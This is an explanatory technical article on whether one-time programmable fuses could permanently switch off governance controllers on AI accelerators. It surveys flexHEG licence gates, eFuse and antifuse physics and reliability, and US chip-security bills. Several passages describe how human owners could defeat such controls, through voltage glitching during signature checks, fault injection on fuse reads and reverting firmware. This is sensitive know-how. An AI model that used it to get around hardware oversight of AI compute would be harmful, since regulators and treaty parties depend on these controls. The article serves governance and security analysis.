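# One-time programmable fuses as permanent off-switches for governance hardware on AI chips

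## What is a one-way fuse, and what would it switch off on an AI chip?

A one-time programmable fuse is a microscopic element on a chip that a circuit can change once, with a pulse of electricity, and cannot change back. Manufacturers use these fuses for permanent settings, such as a serial number or a record that factory testing is over. Two common kinds are eFuses and antifuses. An eFuse is a thin conductor, and programming it with a current permanently raises its resistance. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a programming voltage makes it permanently conductive. Engineers call programming either kind "burning" the fuse.

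Some AI governance proposals would add a tamper-protected controller to AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. The controller could check what the accelerator computes and, in some versions, stop it. A fuse might be a way to switch the controller off permanently once nobody wants it any more.

Suppose a data centre owns 10,000 accelerators of this kind, each sealed in an enclosure with a small processor, the controller, that enforces a cap on the size of AI training runs. Two governments agreed to the cap, and their agreement has now ended. The governments and the owner all want the controllers permanently off and the accelerators still working. An update could remove the cap, but whoever signed it could later sign another that restores the cap. The owner can't cut out the controller either, because the enclosure is designed to destroy the accelerator if anyone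 breaks in. They therefore need a hardware change that no later message can undo, and a fuse is the obvious candidate.

### Fuses, firmware and signatures

Chip designers group eFuses or antifuses into arrays called one-time programmable (OTP) memory. Each bit leaves the factory in one state, say 0, and burning it changes it to 1. No command can change it back, so a counter in OTP memory can only go up. For example, if three burnt bits out of eight mean "version 3", burning a fourth changes the count to "version 4". Burning a bit can also permanently withdraw a permission, provided that the circuit that reads the bit acts on it.

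Firmware is the code that runs a device's low-level functions, and one accelerator usually contains several components with their own firmware. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. The chip stores the matching public key, or a short fingerprint of it, often in OTP memory. The chip can use the public key to check a signature but not to produce one. In a start-up check called secure boot, the chip verifies the firmware's signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

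Secure boot alone can't block old firmware with a known security hole, because the firmware's signature is still valid. An anti-rollback counter blocks it by comparing the firmware's version number with a count stored in fuses, and the chip rejects any older version.

The holder of the signing key therefore decides which firmware a chip runs, even if someone else owns the chip. The owner cannot install firmware that ignores a controller without attacking the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common such attack. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. On a chip without defences, the check may then wrongly pass.

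### The flexHEG proposal

Their report is one of a series from April 2025 on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), starts from a problem of trust between states. Each state might accept limits on its AI development if it could be sure that its rivals kept to the same limits, but inspectors who could establish that would also see much that the rivals want to keep secret. FlexHEG would have an on-site device do the checking instead.

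That device, the guarantee processor, is an auxiliary processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. Ideally, it would be open source so that all sides can examine it. It could, for instance, count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and sign a certificate that the total stayed under some limit, without disclosing the total.

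A sealed package surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor. It contains sensors, which might include a mesh of fine conductors whose resistance changes when someone drills through it, and it might have a battery to keep the sensors running when the mains power is off. The guarantee processor, package and sensors together make up the governance enclosure.

In its simplest configuration, the guarantee processor only reports. Enforcement is optional: if the firmware contains rules, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks them. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules, from the owner alone up to a quorum of states. Signed updates can change both the rules and who must approve the next update, and they may need approval from several parties. Since an owner might prefer not to install a stricter rule, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update at a regular,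 programmable interval, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrives.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the accelerator needs a periodic licence, which is a signed message that also states a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if its clock shows that too much time has passed since the last licence, or if its own firmware is older than the licence allows. A designer could place this kind of logic, called a licence gate, on the accelerator's data path or scatter many small gates across the chip. Licences can travel by any channel, so even a data centre with no internet connection could use them. Short intervals bring new rules into force quickly but burden the operators. If a device counts processor cycles instead of reading a clock, an operator could secretly leave chips idle and save up the permitted usage.

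### Why a remote off-switch has to be a licence that expires

If a chip stops only when an authority orders it to, an owner who expects the order can filter it out or disconnect the machine, because the owner controls the cables. The chip then keeps running. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues call a time-limited licence the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. Blocking messages doesn't help the owner of a chip with such a licence, because the chip stops when no message arrives. Engineers say that such a system fails closed: the accelerator stops when the controller is missing or faulty, or has no valid authorisation. A system that fails open lets the accelerator run freely in the same circumstances.

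This method is reliable but slow, because the authority has to wait for the licence to expire. A three-month licence issued on 1 January keeps the chip running until the end of March, whatever the owner does in between.

If the body that issued the data centre's licences dissolves when the agreement ends, nobody will sign the next licence, and 10,000 accelerators will stop within three months even though no one wants them to. To prevent this, somebody has to keep the signing key and go on using it for as long as the accelerators are worth running, which also leaves that key holder with the power to stop them.

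The flexHEG reports offer a partial remedy called a baseline ruleset, a simple and fairly restrictive set of rules to which a device reverts when its licence runs out. It might allow work only in small clusters, or allow specific models that authorities have signed as safe. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that slows the owner's accelerators but that nobody can revoke. If those irrevocable rules had a security flaw, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation.

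A licence with no expiry date would come closer to what the parties want, because the owner could refuse every later update. But it would still be only weakly permanent. A fault or an intruder could erase the licence unless the designers stored it in OTP memory, and the guarantee processor would stay in the machine and accept a validly signed update from anyone able to deliver one.

### Destroying the chip or retiring its controller

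Fuses do appear in the flexHEG reports, but their purpose there is to permanently disable the accelerator. Visible traces of tampering are enough if the parties only want to check how someone has used the chips. A guarantee about future use requires more, because an owner willing to break the agreement openly could disable the guarantee processor and keep using the chips. To prevent this, tampering must also make the accelerator unusable.

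Petrie and colleagues sketch a tamper response that can blow a large number of microscopic fuses on the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne specify thousands or millions of antifuse bits, embedded throughout the accelerator, which would work only with a particular pattern of burnt and unburnt bits. If sensors detected a breach, the response would burn bits across the chip and permanently disable it. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but designers would have to integrate it deeply into the chip from the start, so nobody could add it to existing accelerators. For those, they suggest capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into critical parts of the chip or, more experimentally, a reactive material called nanothermite that would burn those parts out.

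A destruction fuse permanently disables the accelerator, while a retirement fuse would permanently switch off the governance enclosure and leave the accelerator working. The two could use identical cells, because the surrounding logic determines what a burnt bit disables. Sensors trigger destruction against the owner's will, but the owner would normally welcome retirement and might try to forge the command that triggers it.

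Neither flexHEG report includes a retirement fuse in its account of tamper response, updates or licences. The omission is understandable, because one design goal is to stop owners from getting out of a commitment later by disabling the guarantee system. A retirement fuse would give every accelerator a built-in way to disable that system, which anyone trying to cheat would want to use.

The reports do describe milder ways to limit the controller. Under a binding commitment, an owner submits chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot revoke them early. When the period ends, the guarantee processor remains in place for the next commitment. The original flexHEG concept, which David "davidad" Dalrymple developed, was more ambitious. Its rules would restrict what future rules could contain, so that no later update could add, for example, a duty to report back to the authorities. Petrie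 and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible, at least in early devices. It would require a formal language precise enough to define a "kill switch" or a "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, because nobody could update it. Even then, the people who set the rules might not agree to limit their own power.

A retirement fuse would avoid the problem of defining what the controller may never do, because it removes the controller entirely. Reluctant rule-makers could still refuse to burn it, though. Along with the restrictions, it would also end services that the owner may value, such as signed certificates about past work and the encryption that protects a company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) from theft.

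To count as a permanent off-switch, a retirement fuse must leave no residual control path after it is burned, meaning no way for anyone to restrict, monitor or disable the accelerator. Burning the fuse must also not brick the accelerator (make it permanently unusable).

A burn could easily fail the first test. Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware might make existing accelerators depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, even without a guarantee processor. That would still be possible after the burn if the manufacturer kept the accelerator's signing key. A burn could just as easily brick the accelerator. A licence gate fails closed, so disabling only the guarantee processor would also cut off the approvals the accelerator needs to run. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response entirely separate from that processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.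 A burn that disabled only the processor would therefore leave the tamper sensors live, and a false alarm years later could still destroy the accelerator.

These requirements conflict. Tying the accelerator more tightly to its controller makes cheating harder, but it also makes it more likely that retiring the controller will disable the accelerator too. A bypass that lets the accelerator run alone would solve this, but it would also give attackers a target. No AI chip is publicly known to have a retirement fuse, so the relevant measurements come from other devices, including game consoles and phones, and applying them to accelerators requires inference.

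### Where governance hardware stands in late 2026

The governance enclosure itself is still a design. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility. He placed on-chip metering, under which he discusses flexHEG, among those that still require research and lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype, but its function is to measure power use in detail. They roughly estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work on integrated flexHEG hardware for such chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. This includes one to four years to change the leading chip designs and about three to four more for the previous generation to become obsolete.

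American law is moving towards something much milder than a licence gate. The Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips to China and other restricted destinations, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act* page, the bill was introduced in the House in May 2025, and a committee voted 42 to 0 in its favour in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to be included in the annual defence package. Congress had not yet released or passed the final package at that point.

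The bill is cautious about features that disable chips. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it in June as an amendment to the House defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). That version accepts on-site audits as an alternative to electronic tracking. It also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This clause is a rule for interpreting the Act, not a ban, because it leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers untouched. Eastland reports that the bill changed little in the negotiations, but until the final text is published, nobody outside them can be sure that the clause survived.

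Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that if the Act passes, officials will be able to learn where a diverted chip is but not to switch it off. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each processor would have to verify its licence before it connected.

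## How is a fuse bit changed, and does it stay changed?

A retirement fuse might sit unused for years, and would then have to change once, on command, and keep its new state for as long as the accelerator runs. Whether it can do this depends on what happens to its materials when one circuit burns it, and on how another circuit later detects whether it is burnt. Chip makers have studied both questions for more than two decades in processors, memory chips and microcontrollers.

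### Burning an eFuse

The classic eFuse is a narrow strip of polysilicon (silicon made up of many small crystals) with a thin layer of silicide on top, a compound of silicon and a metal such as cobalt or nickel. Silicide conducts much better than cold polysilicon, so it carries most of the current. Wide pads at either end connect the strip, called the link, to the rest of the circuit, and a transistor switches the current on and off. The gates of ordinary transistors used to consist of the same two layers, so manufacturers could make fuses without adding a process step.

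Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002), in *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*, introduced a version developed at IBM and Infineon. An intact link had a resistance of about 120 ohms. To burn it, they applied 3.3 volts and switched the transistor on for 200 microseconds, and the current peaked at 10 milliamperes. The link is so thin that even this small current produces a very high current density. If the link's cross-section measured 0.2 by 0.2 micrometres, for example, the density would be 250,000 amperes per square millimetre, tens of thousands of times that in household wiring.

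The current heats the link. Lee, Fowler and colleagues (2011), in *Blowing of Polysilicon Fuses*, describe the temperature T of a fuse with a simple heat balance:

v C dT/dt = I²R − κ s (T − T₀) / d

The left side is the heat that raises the fuse's temperature, where v is the fuse's volume and C its heat capacity per unit volume. I²R is the heat that the current I produces in the resistance R. The last term is the heat that escapes through the surrounding glass, where κ is the glass's thermal conductivity, s the fuse's surface area, d the distance the heat travels and T₀ room temperature. In the 2002 fuse, the hot link had a resistance of about 360 ohms, so 10 milliamperes produced about 36 milliwatts, roughly what a small indicator LED uses. This was enough to heat the link to an estimated 850 °C because it is only about a micrometre long.

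At that temperature, the flowing electrons push the metal atoms along the link, an effect called electromigration. Chip designers normally try to prevent it because it wears out wires. The number of atoms that cross a unit of area each second is

J = (N D / kT) × q × E

where N is the density of atoms, q their effective charge, E the electric field and k Boltzmann's constant. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how readily the atoms move through the material. D rises steeply with temperature, so atoms that hardly move at room temperature move quickly at 850 °C.

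A gap opens in the link only where more atoms leave than arrive. Kothandaraman and colleagues created this imbalance by making the negative pad, the cathode, much larger than the link. The large pad stays cooler, so cobalt flows away along the hot link faster than the pad can replace it. X-ray analysis of burnt fuses showed practically no cobalt near the cathode and a surplus near the positive end. When the researchers reversed the current, the depleted area appeared at the other end, which is strong evidence that electromigration caused it.

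The polysilicon underneath conducts well when it is very hot, so current continues to flow and the process continues even where the silicide has gone. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, describes the burn as self-limiting because the current stops once all the silicide has moved. In the 2002 measurements, though, the current fluctuated for the first 50 microseconds and then stayed nearly constant until the pulse ended. The resistance rose as the link cooled, reaching a few million ohms, more than 10,000 times the original value. This is higher than bare polysilicon would give, and Kothandaraman and colleagues suspect that the boron atoms that make the polysilicon conductive had also moved or separated out.

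When the researchers strengthened the pulse by raising the voltage on the transistor's gate above 1.5 volts, the current lasted only 1 to 5 microseconds and the link burst instead, typically in the middle, whichever way the current flowed. Lee and colleagues explain how this can happen in a tungsten-silicide fuse at 4.8 to 6 volts. The link melts, along with parts of the pads and the surrounding glass. The current drives the molten fuse material towards one end. Molten glass moves in behind it and squeezes the link until it tears, leaving a void. Their electron micrograph of a burnt fuse shows the void and a layer of glass across the link.

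Kothandaraman and colleagues concluded that controlled migration is a safer way to make a permanent change than bursting the link. They report that migration gave a high and predictable resistance without damaging the surroundings. Bursting leaves a hole in the link, but they found that ruptured links behave inconsistently and are unstable when the chip repeatedly heats up and cools down.

Later designs burn faster and take up less space. An IBM paper, *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007), describes a 4-kilobit array for 65-nanometre chips. Each cell contains a nickel-silicide fuse and its transistor, and occupies 6.2 square micrometres. Burning a fuse takes 20 microseconds at 1.5 volts. A thousand such cells would cover less than a hundredth of a square millimetre, so the cells of a retirement fuse would take up a negligible part of an accelerator.

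### Why newer chips use metal fuses

Polysilicon fuses depended on polysilicon gates, so manufacturers lost the layer they used for fuses when they switched to metal gates to make smaller transistors. Gibb (2015), in *A Look at Metal eFuses*, reports that the reverse-engineering company TechInsights first saw the replacement in an Intel processor from about 2009, made in a 32-nanometre process. Intel had moved the fuses up into the metal layers. A metal fuse is a tiny wire that melts and breaks, much like a household fuse.

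*High-Density 3-D Metal-Fuse PROM featuring 1.37um2 1T1R Bit Cell* describes Intel's 32-nanometre fuse design. The fuse sits above its transistor, which shrinks the cell to 1.37 square micrometres. In the reported tests, a 2-volt, one-microsecond pulse burnt every bit successfully.

Burning a fuse takes a higher voltage than the 1 volt or less that typically runs the logic on a modern chip. Test equipment can supply it in a factory, but a retirement fuse would have to work in a data centre years later, without that equipment. Hutchins, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A High Output Power 1V Charge Pump and Power Switch*, built a circuit for this situation in Intel 4, a recent Intel process. Their metal fuses need 1.6 to 2.1 volts and tens of milliamperes. A charge pump on the chip produces this from the normal supply of about 1 volt, by charging and switching capacitors to add voltage in stages.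 Without regulation, the pump's output could rise to around 3 volts when little current flows, enough to damage nearby transistors, so a feedback circuit holds it at the chosen level. Firmware waits for a signal that the voltage is high enough before it starts the burn. At other times, a switch connects the fuses to the ordinary supply for reading or cuts off their power.

Burning fuses in the field is therefore an established technique on the kind of process used to make advanced processors. It requires a working charge pump and firmware that will carry out the burn, and anyone who can withhold the programming voltage can prevent it.

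### Burning an antifuse

An antifuse uses the gate oxide, the insulating layer between a transistor's gate and the silicon channel below it, which may be only one or two nanometres thick. The designer deliberately makes this oxide break down, which would be a defect in a normal transistor. Every modern chip already has many transistors with this layer, so an antifuse needs no extra manufacturing step.

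Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues took apart the antifuse memory in the RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller, and describe its cells in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025). Each cell is a single transistor whose gate oxide is thick over one part of the channel and thin over the rest. A wire called the word line connects to the gate, and another, the bit line, connects to the thick-oxide end of the channel. To burn a bit, the chip raises the word line to a high voltage and grounds the bit line. The channel under the thick oxide then conducts, which connects the channel under the thin oxide to ground. Nearly the whole voltage now falls across the thin oxide and ruptures it. The thick oxide survives because designers choose a voltage too low to break it.

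The required voltage depends on the oxide. Zonenberg and colleagues give a range of 6 to 10.5 volts for antifuses generally. Lipman's (2009) slides for the antifuse vendor Sidense give about 5 to 8 volts, with an example of 6 volts across 2 nanometres of oxide, a field of 3 billion volts per metre. A small current leaks through the oxide, then grows until it melts a tiny spot. The spot recrystallises as a conducting path, and the current through the gate rises by up to 10,000 times.

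Other cells on the same wires need protection during a burn. Han, Moon and Meyyappan (2017), at NASA's Ames Research Center, built an experimental cell from a nanowire transistor that breaks down at about 4.4 volts. They protect a neighbouring cell on the same word line by applying 2.5 volts to that cell's bit line, which reduces the voltage across its oxide to a level the oxide can withstand.

Antifuses also work in metal-gate processes because those transistors still have a thin insulating layer under the gate. *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS* (Chou, Li and colleagues) describes a 16-kilobit array made in TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The designer of a retirement fuse for an advanced accelerator could therefore choose either a metal eFuse, which needs a fairly large current at a modest voltage, or an antifuse, which needs a high voltage.

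### Reading a resistance as a digit

Burning a fuse changes its resistance. A circuit called a sense amplifier converts this to a 0 or a 1 by comparing the resistance, or the current through the fuse, with a threshold. To read an antifuse, the RP2350 raises the word line and pulls the bit line weakly towards ground. If the antifuse is intact, the bit line stays low and the chip reads 0. If it is burnt, current from the word line flows through the broken oxide and pulls the bit line up, and the chip reads 1.

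The difference between the two states is usually very large. In Han and colleagues' cells, about 1 microampere flowed through a burnt antifuse and about 1 picoampere through an intact one, a ratio of a million. The difference is much smaller in some eFuses. Zonenberg and colleagues cite a silicide fuse whose resistance rose from 150 ohms to at least 3,000 ohms when burnt.

Suppose that a sense amplifier counts any eFuse above 5,000 ohms as burnt. An intact fuse at 120 ohms reads 0 and a well-burnt one at 2 million ohms reads 1, and neither is anywhere near the threshold. A badly burnt fuse at 6,000 ohms also reads 1. But if its resistance drops by a fifth, or if a change in temperature or supply voltage shifts the amplifier's threshold a little, the same fuse reads 0. For a retirement fuse, that would mean that the controller came back to life although nobody had repaired anything. (An attacker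 could also cause a misread on purpose, by fault injection.)

Manufacturers look for such bits with a margin read, a second reading against a stricter threshold. If the threshold in the example rises to 100,000 ohms, the fuse at 6,000 ohms fails and the one at 2 million still passes. Hutchins and colleagues ran margin reads at −40, 30 and 125 °C, since a bit that passes at one temperature may fail at another. A data centre retiring its controllers could likewise accept a burn only after the bit had passed a margin read.

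Another common safeguard is an error-correcting code, which stores extra check bits calculated from the data so that the chip can repair a misread bit. Software can use each 24-bit row of the RP2350's antifuse memory as either 16 bits of data with error correction or 24 raw bits. Zonenberg and colleagues note that the raw form allows software to write to the same row more than once, for example to move a device from one lifecycle state to the next. Error correction interferes with this because changing the data also changes the check bits, and some of those would have to go from 1 back to 0, which OTP memory does not allow. A retirement bit has the same problem if it shares a row with settings that the factory has already written. It would need its own row or simpler protection, such as several copies of the bit and a majority vote.

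Reading a fuse can also wear it. Ang, Tumakha and colleagues (2007) warn in *NiSi Polysilicon Fuse Reliability in 65-nm Logic CMOS Technology* that the read current has to stay below the level at which silicide starts to migrate, or reading will gradually change unburnt fuses. This could matter for a retirement fuse that a chip reads at every start for years, because an intact fuse that came to read as burnt would retire a controller that was still supposed to be working.

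### Weak burns, drift and regrowth

Most problems with fuses start with the original burn. Fuses in the same array differ slightly, so a single burn setting can leave a few only partly burnt. These appear as a "tail" in the distribution of resistances. Belova, Allman and Tibbitts found that thinner cobalt silicide greatly reduced the number of partly burnt fuses (*Characterization and qualification of deep-submicron OTP poly-fuse memory*, 2013). Park, Iyer and colleagues at IBM used resistance measurements, physical analysis and sense-circuit readings to define a range of safe burning conditions (*Reliability Qualification of CoSi2 Electrical Fuse for 90Nm Technology*, 2006).

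Repeating a failed burn may not help. Tonti (2008) writes in *eFuse Design and Reliability* that almost all eFuse types get only "one chance". This is probably because a partly burnt link has a higher resistance, so a second pulse at the same voltage drives less current through it and may not heat it enough to complete the burn.

Antifuses can also be weakly burned. The oxide may suffer a soft breakdown, which leaves a poor conducting path, before the hard breakdown that makes a good one. Design & Reuse's *Importance of Dynamic Programming for Achieving Hard Breakdown in Anti-Fuse Technology* argues that every oxide differs, so each cell needs its own burning time. A fixed pulse would then leave some cells with only a soft breakdown. The article promotes a way of adjusting the pulse, so its account of other designs is not neutral. However, Han and colleagues also describe weak bits as a frequent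 problem in one older type of antifuse cell, where the breakdown sometimes occurs in the wrong place. The split oxide used in the RP2350 reduces the problem by steering the breakdown towards the edge of the thin part.

Heat can alter a cell after it has been burnt. Han and colleagues kept cells at 200 °C and saw the current through burnt cells fall early in the test. They attribute this to annealing, in which heat partly repairs the damage along a soft-breakdown path. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an antifuse repairing itself. The currents through burnt and intact cells still differed by a factor of more than 10,000, so the bit was far from erased, but the test lasted only on the order of 100 minutes.

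In *Phase transformation of programmed NiSi electrical fuse*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2011) baked burnt nickel-silicide eFuses from Samsung at 250 °C and watched them under an electron microscope. A new nickel-silicon compound grew in the links during the bake and changed their resistance, which the researchers call an improvement. In *Reliability investigations on the programming currents of 28nm metal e-Fuse*, Zhao, Zhao and Chien (2017) exposed metal eFuses to high temperatures and to repeated heating and cooling. Only the fuses burnt with too much current changed resistance. This agrees with what Kothandaraman and colleagues saw 15 years earlier in ruptured links made of silicide rather than metal.

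Some vendors go further and warn that a burnt eFuse can grow back together. Synopsys' *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory* refers to "re-growth issues sometimes seen with eFuses" and says that antifuses do not have them. Synopsys sells antifuse memory, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the bake at Samsung shows that material inside a burnt link can still rearrange itself at 250 °C, far above an accelerator's operating temperature. It is reasonable to test for regrowth, though the tests described below did not find it in well-burnt fuses.

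### How often burnt bits fail

Belova and colleagues ran the largest test with a clear count. They used cobalt-silicide fuses of about 80 ohms, made in an old 0.25-micrometre process, and chose burning conditions that raised the resistance above 1 million ohms without leaving a void. They then kept 3.9 million burnt fuses, from three production lots, at 125 or 150 °C for up to 2,000 hours. No bits failed, and the resistances did not drift significantly.

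By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in 3.9 million gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.8 per million. If that rate applied to the data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each with a single retirement fuse, the chance of any fuse reverting would be less than 1 per cent.

The test lasted under three months, whereas an accelerator may run for many years. Engineers bridge the gap by assuming that heat speeds up ageing in a predictable way, according to the formula

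acceleration = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where the temperatures are in kelvins and Eₐ, the activation energy, measures how strongly the ageing process depends on temperature. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, 2,000 hours at 150 °C correspond to about 14 years at 75 °C. With 0.5 electronvolts, they correspond to little more than four. The result therefore depends heavily on which process causes the ageing, and a designer would have to measure that for the actual fuse.

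Results from newer processes are also good, but they measure different things. Hutchins and colleagues report that more than 99.9 per cent of burns succeeded in Intel 4, from −40 to 125 °C and at supply voltages as low as 0.95 volts. Every chip that started up correctly also completed its burns and passed the margin read. On its own, the 99.9 per cent figure would allow up to ten failed burns among 10,000 single-fuse accelerators. That failure rate is far higher than the rate at which Belova and colleagues' fuses could have reverted, but a failed burn does less damage to a retirement scheme. A margin read reveals it at once, while the parties are still present and can burn a spare bit, whereas a bit that reverts five years later may go unnoticed until the controller starts blocking work again.

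Chou and colleagues report the results closest to what a retirement fuse would need. For their 5-nanometre antifuses, they give an intrinsic error rate below one bit per billion after burning in the field, and data retention for 10 years at 125 °C. The retention figure is presumably extrapolated from a shorter test, like the one above. Another vendor, Attopsemi (2018), announced that its 22-nanometre fuses had survived 1,000 hours at 250 °C with no defects in "tens of millions". The company said this holds if the customer burns the fuses within its specifications. *A Commercial Field-Programmable Dense eFUSE Array Memory with 99.999% Sense Yield* describes an array that IBM built for 45-nanometre chips, which was also meant to be burned in the field.

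Belova and colleagues burnt their fuses before heating them, and most of this work used the same order. A retirement fuse would instead spend years next to a hot accelerator before being burnt by a charge pump and transistor that had aged along with it. Kothandaraman and colleagues and the IBM team of 2006 both found that unburnt fuses remained stable in reliability tests. This is somewhat reassuring about the fuse itself, but stability doesn't guarantee that a fuse will still burn well after ten years. Before anyone relied on retirement fuses, the manufacturer would need to age complete chips, burn the fuses, and then age the chips again.

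### What "irreversible" means

No ordinary electrical command turns a burnt bit back into an intact one. In an eFuse, reversing the current would not push the silicide back, because electromigration needs a hot link and a burnt link's high resistance prevents the current from heating it. At 3.3 volts, a link of 2 million ohms carries less than 2 microamperes, about 6,000 times less than the current that burnt it. Kothandaraman and colleagues make the same point about reading, where the high resistance keeps the current too low to undo the burn. This protection is weaker in a poorly burnt fuse, which is another reason to require a margin read.

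A voltage can break down the oxide in an antifuse but cannot rebuild it. Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues treat oxide breakdown as permanent in a device that derives a chip's secret key from which transistors in an array have broken down. The device depends on that permanence because it forms the key once and must read the same key for the rest of the chip's life.

Antifuses were also supposed to be unreadable from outside, but in 2025 Zonenberg and colleagues recovered data from the RP2350's antifuses by imaging them with a focused ion beam. This matters for keys that have to stay secret, but reading a burnt bit does not restore it.

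The remaining risk is that a marginal bit is misread. The physical change persists, but a circuit that acts on the reading behaves as though the fuse had never been burned. The permanence of a retirement fuse would therefore depend on the fuse, the sense amplifier that reads it, and how carefully someone checked the burn.

Unburnt bits are less permanent. Anyone with access to the programming circuit can burn them later, and they can also change by accident. Han and colleagues gave unburnt cells 1,000 of the pulses that a cell receives when a circuit burns its neighbours. The leakage through them rose by up to ten times but stayed far below the current through a burnt cell. When Zonenberg and colleagues were preparing a chip for imaging, a beam of argon ions accidentally turned every antifuse in the array into a 1.

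A designer can at least make later burns detectable by storing a setting in a pair of bits, as 01 or 10. Burning the remaining bit gives 11, which the chip can detect as invalid. But the chip cannot undo the burn, so any power that someone could gain by burning another bit would remain after the governance hardware is retired. That includes the power to disable the accelerator by burning the destruction fuses that Petrie and Aarne propose.

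## How does a burnt bit disable a circuit, and can the circuit be revived?

A fuse usually disables a circuit by storing a bit that other circuits read and act on, rather than by cutting a wire in the circuit itself. Making the chip misread or ignore the bit is therefore enough to revive the circuit, even though the fuse stays burnt. Researchers did this in 2024 to the RP2350, the microcontroller whose antifuses Zonenberg and colleagues imaged.

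### The path from the fuse to the circuit

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, a small security processor used to verify the firmware and identity of a larger system. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the OTP controller, the fuses form a memory array that outputs only a few bits at a time. At power-up, the controller reads the array, checks the values for errors and copies the most important ones into registers, small stores made of ordinary transistors. The hardware takes these settings from the registers, never directly from the fuses. Logic gates connected to the registers then switch functions on or off.

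In one of the data centre's accelerators, a burnt retirement fuse would put a 1 in such a register, which would block the guarantee processor. The block would fail if the controller read the fuse as 0, if a disturbance changed the register to 0, or if the gates after the register malfunctioned. The fuse would still be burnt in all three cases, so the next undisturbed start would restore the block.

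OpenTitan's registers load most new fuse values only at the next power-up. If 10,000 accelerators used this design, the governance hardware would still control each one after the burn until it restarted. Anyone verifying that the hardware had been retired would have to check after the restart.

Until the fuse controller has finished reading the fuses, its registers output a default value. OpenTitan's designers chose defaults that unlock nothing, so an attacker who disrupts the read gains no access. They also recommend treating a memory full of 0s or full of 1s as invalid wherever possible. The safe default for a debug port is "closed", but a retirement fuse has no obviously safe default. If the default is "governance controller active", a disrupted read revives a retired controller. If it is "governance controller retired", a disrupted read frees an accelerator that is still bound by an agreement.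 The parties would probably accept the risk of revival, because before retirement the owner has both the chip and a motive to fake the burn.

### Four ways to act on the bit

The simplest method is a firmware check. The firmware would read the bit at every start and, if it was burnt, skip the code that enforces the rules. OpenTitan already reserves part of its OTP memory for settings that only change how software behaves. Whoever held the signing key could undo the retirement with an ordinary update that removed the check. An attacker without the key would have to get past secure boot or make the processor skip the instruction that tests the bit. Designers can put the check in read-only memory, where no update can change it, but making the processor skip the instruction would still defeat it.

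A hardware enable signal can disable a circuit without relying on firmware. In OpenTitan, for example, the processor can't run any code unless a particular signal is on, so it can't run code to switch that signal on. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the lifecycle controller describes each of these signals as using four wires, which carry 0101 for "on" and 1010 for "off". Every other combination is invalid, so a disturbance would have to flip all four bits at once to turn "off" into "on". The disabled function can still return if the controller misreads the fuses or something corrupts the register, because the signal would then carry the wrong value.

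Designers could also remove the circuit's clock or power. A circuit without a clock performs no steps, and one without power loses whatever its registers held. However, the register that holds the fuse's value would normally control the power switch too, so a misread fuse could turn the circuit back on. A very brief disturbance still might not revive the circuit, since it would have to stay on long enough to start up.

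If the circuit's power supply ran through the fuse, burning the fuse would physically cut the power. But the eFuse in Kothandaraman and colleagues' experiments burnt at 10 milliamperes, and many small processors draw more than that in normal use. A larger fuse on the circuit board could carry the current, but anyone with access to the board could bridge the burnt fuse with a wire.

Destroying a key, by contrast, leaves no correct value to read. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes this for Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips. When someone scraps a chip, the hardware erases the secrets in its fuses, presumably by burning all the remaining bits. A function that needs the key can then return only if someone kept a copy.

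Destroying a secret key disables only the functions that need it. The guarantee processor signs certificates with a private key, so destroying that key would permanently stop it from signing them. The processor could still check licences, which requires only a public key, and block the accelerator, which requires no key.

### Why manufacturers keep a way back in

A debug port is a connection that lets an engineer halt a chip's processor, read its memory and run code on it. Test modes give access to the individual storage elements of the chip's logic. Manufacturers need both to develop and test a chip, but in a finished product they would let anyone with the right cable take control. Before shipping, manufacturers therefore burn bits that disable both.

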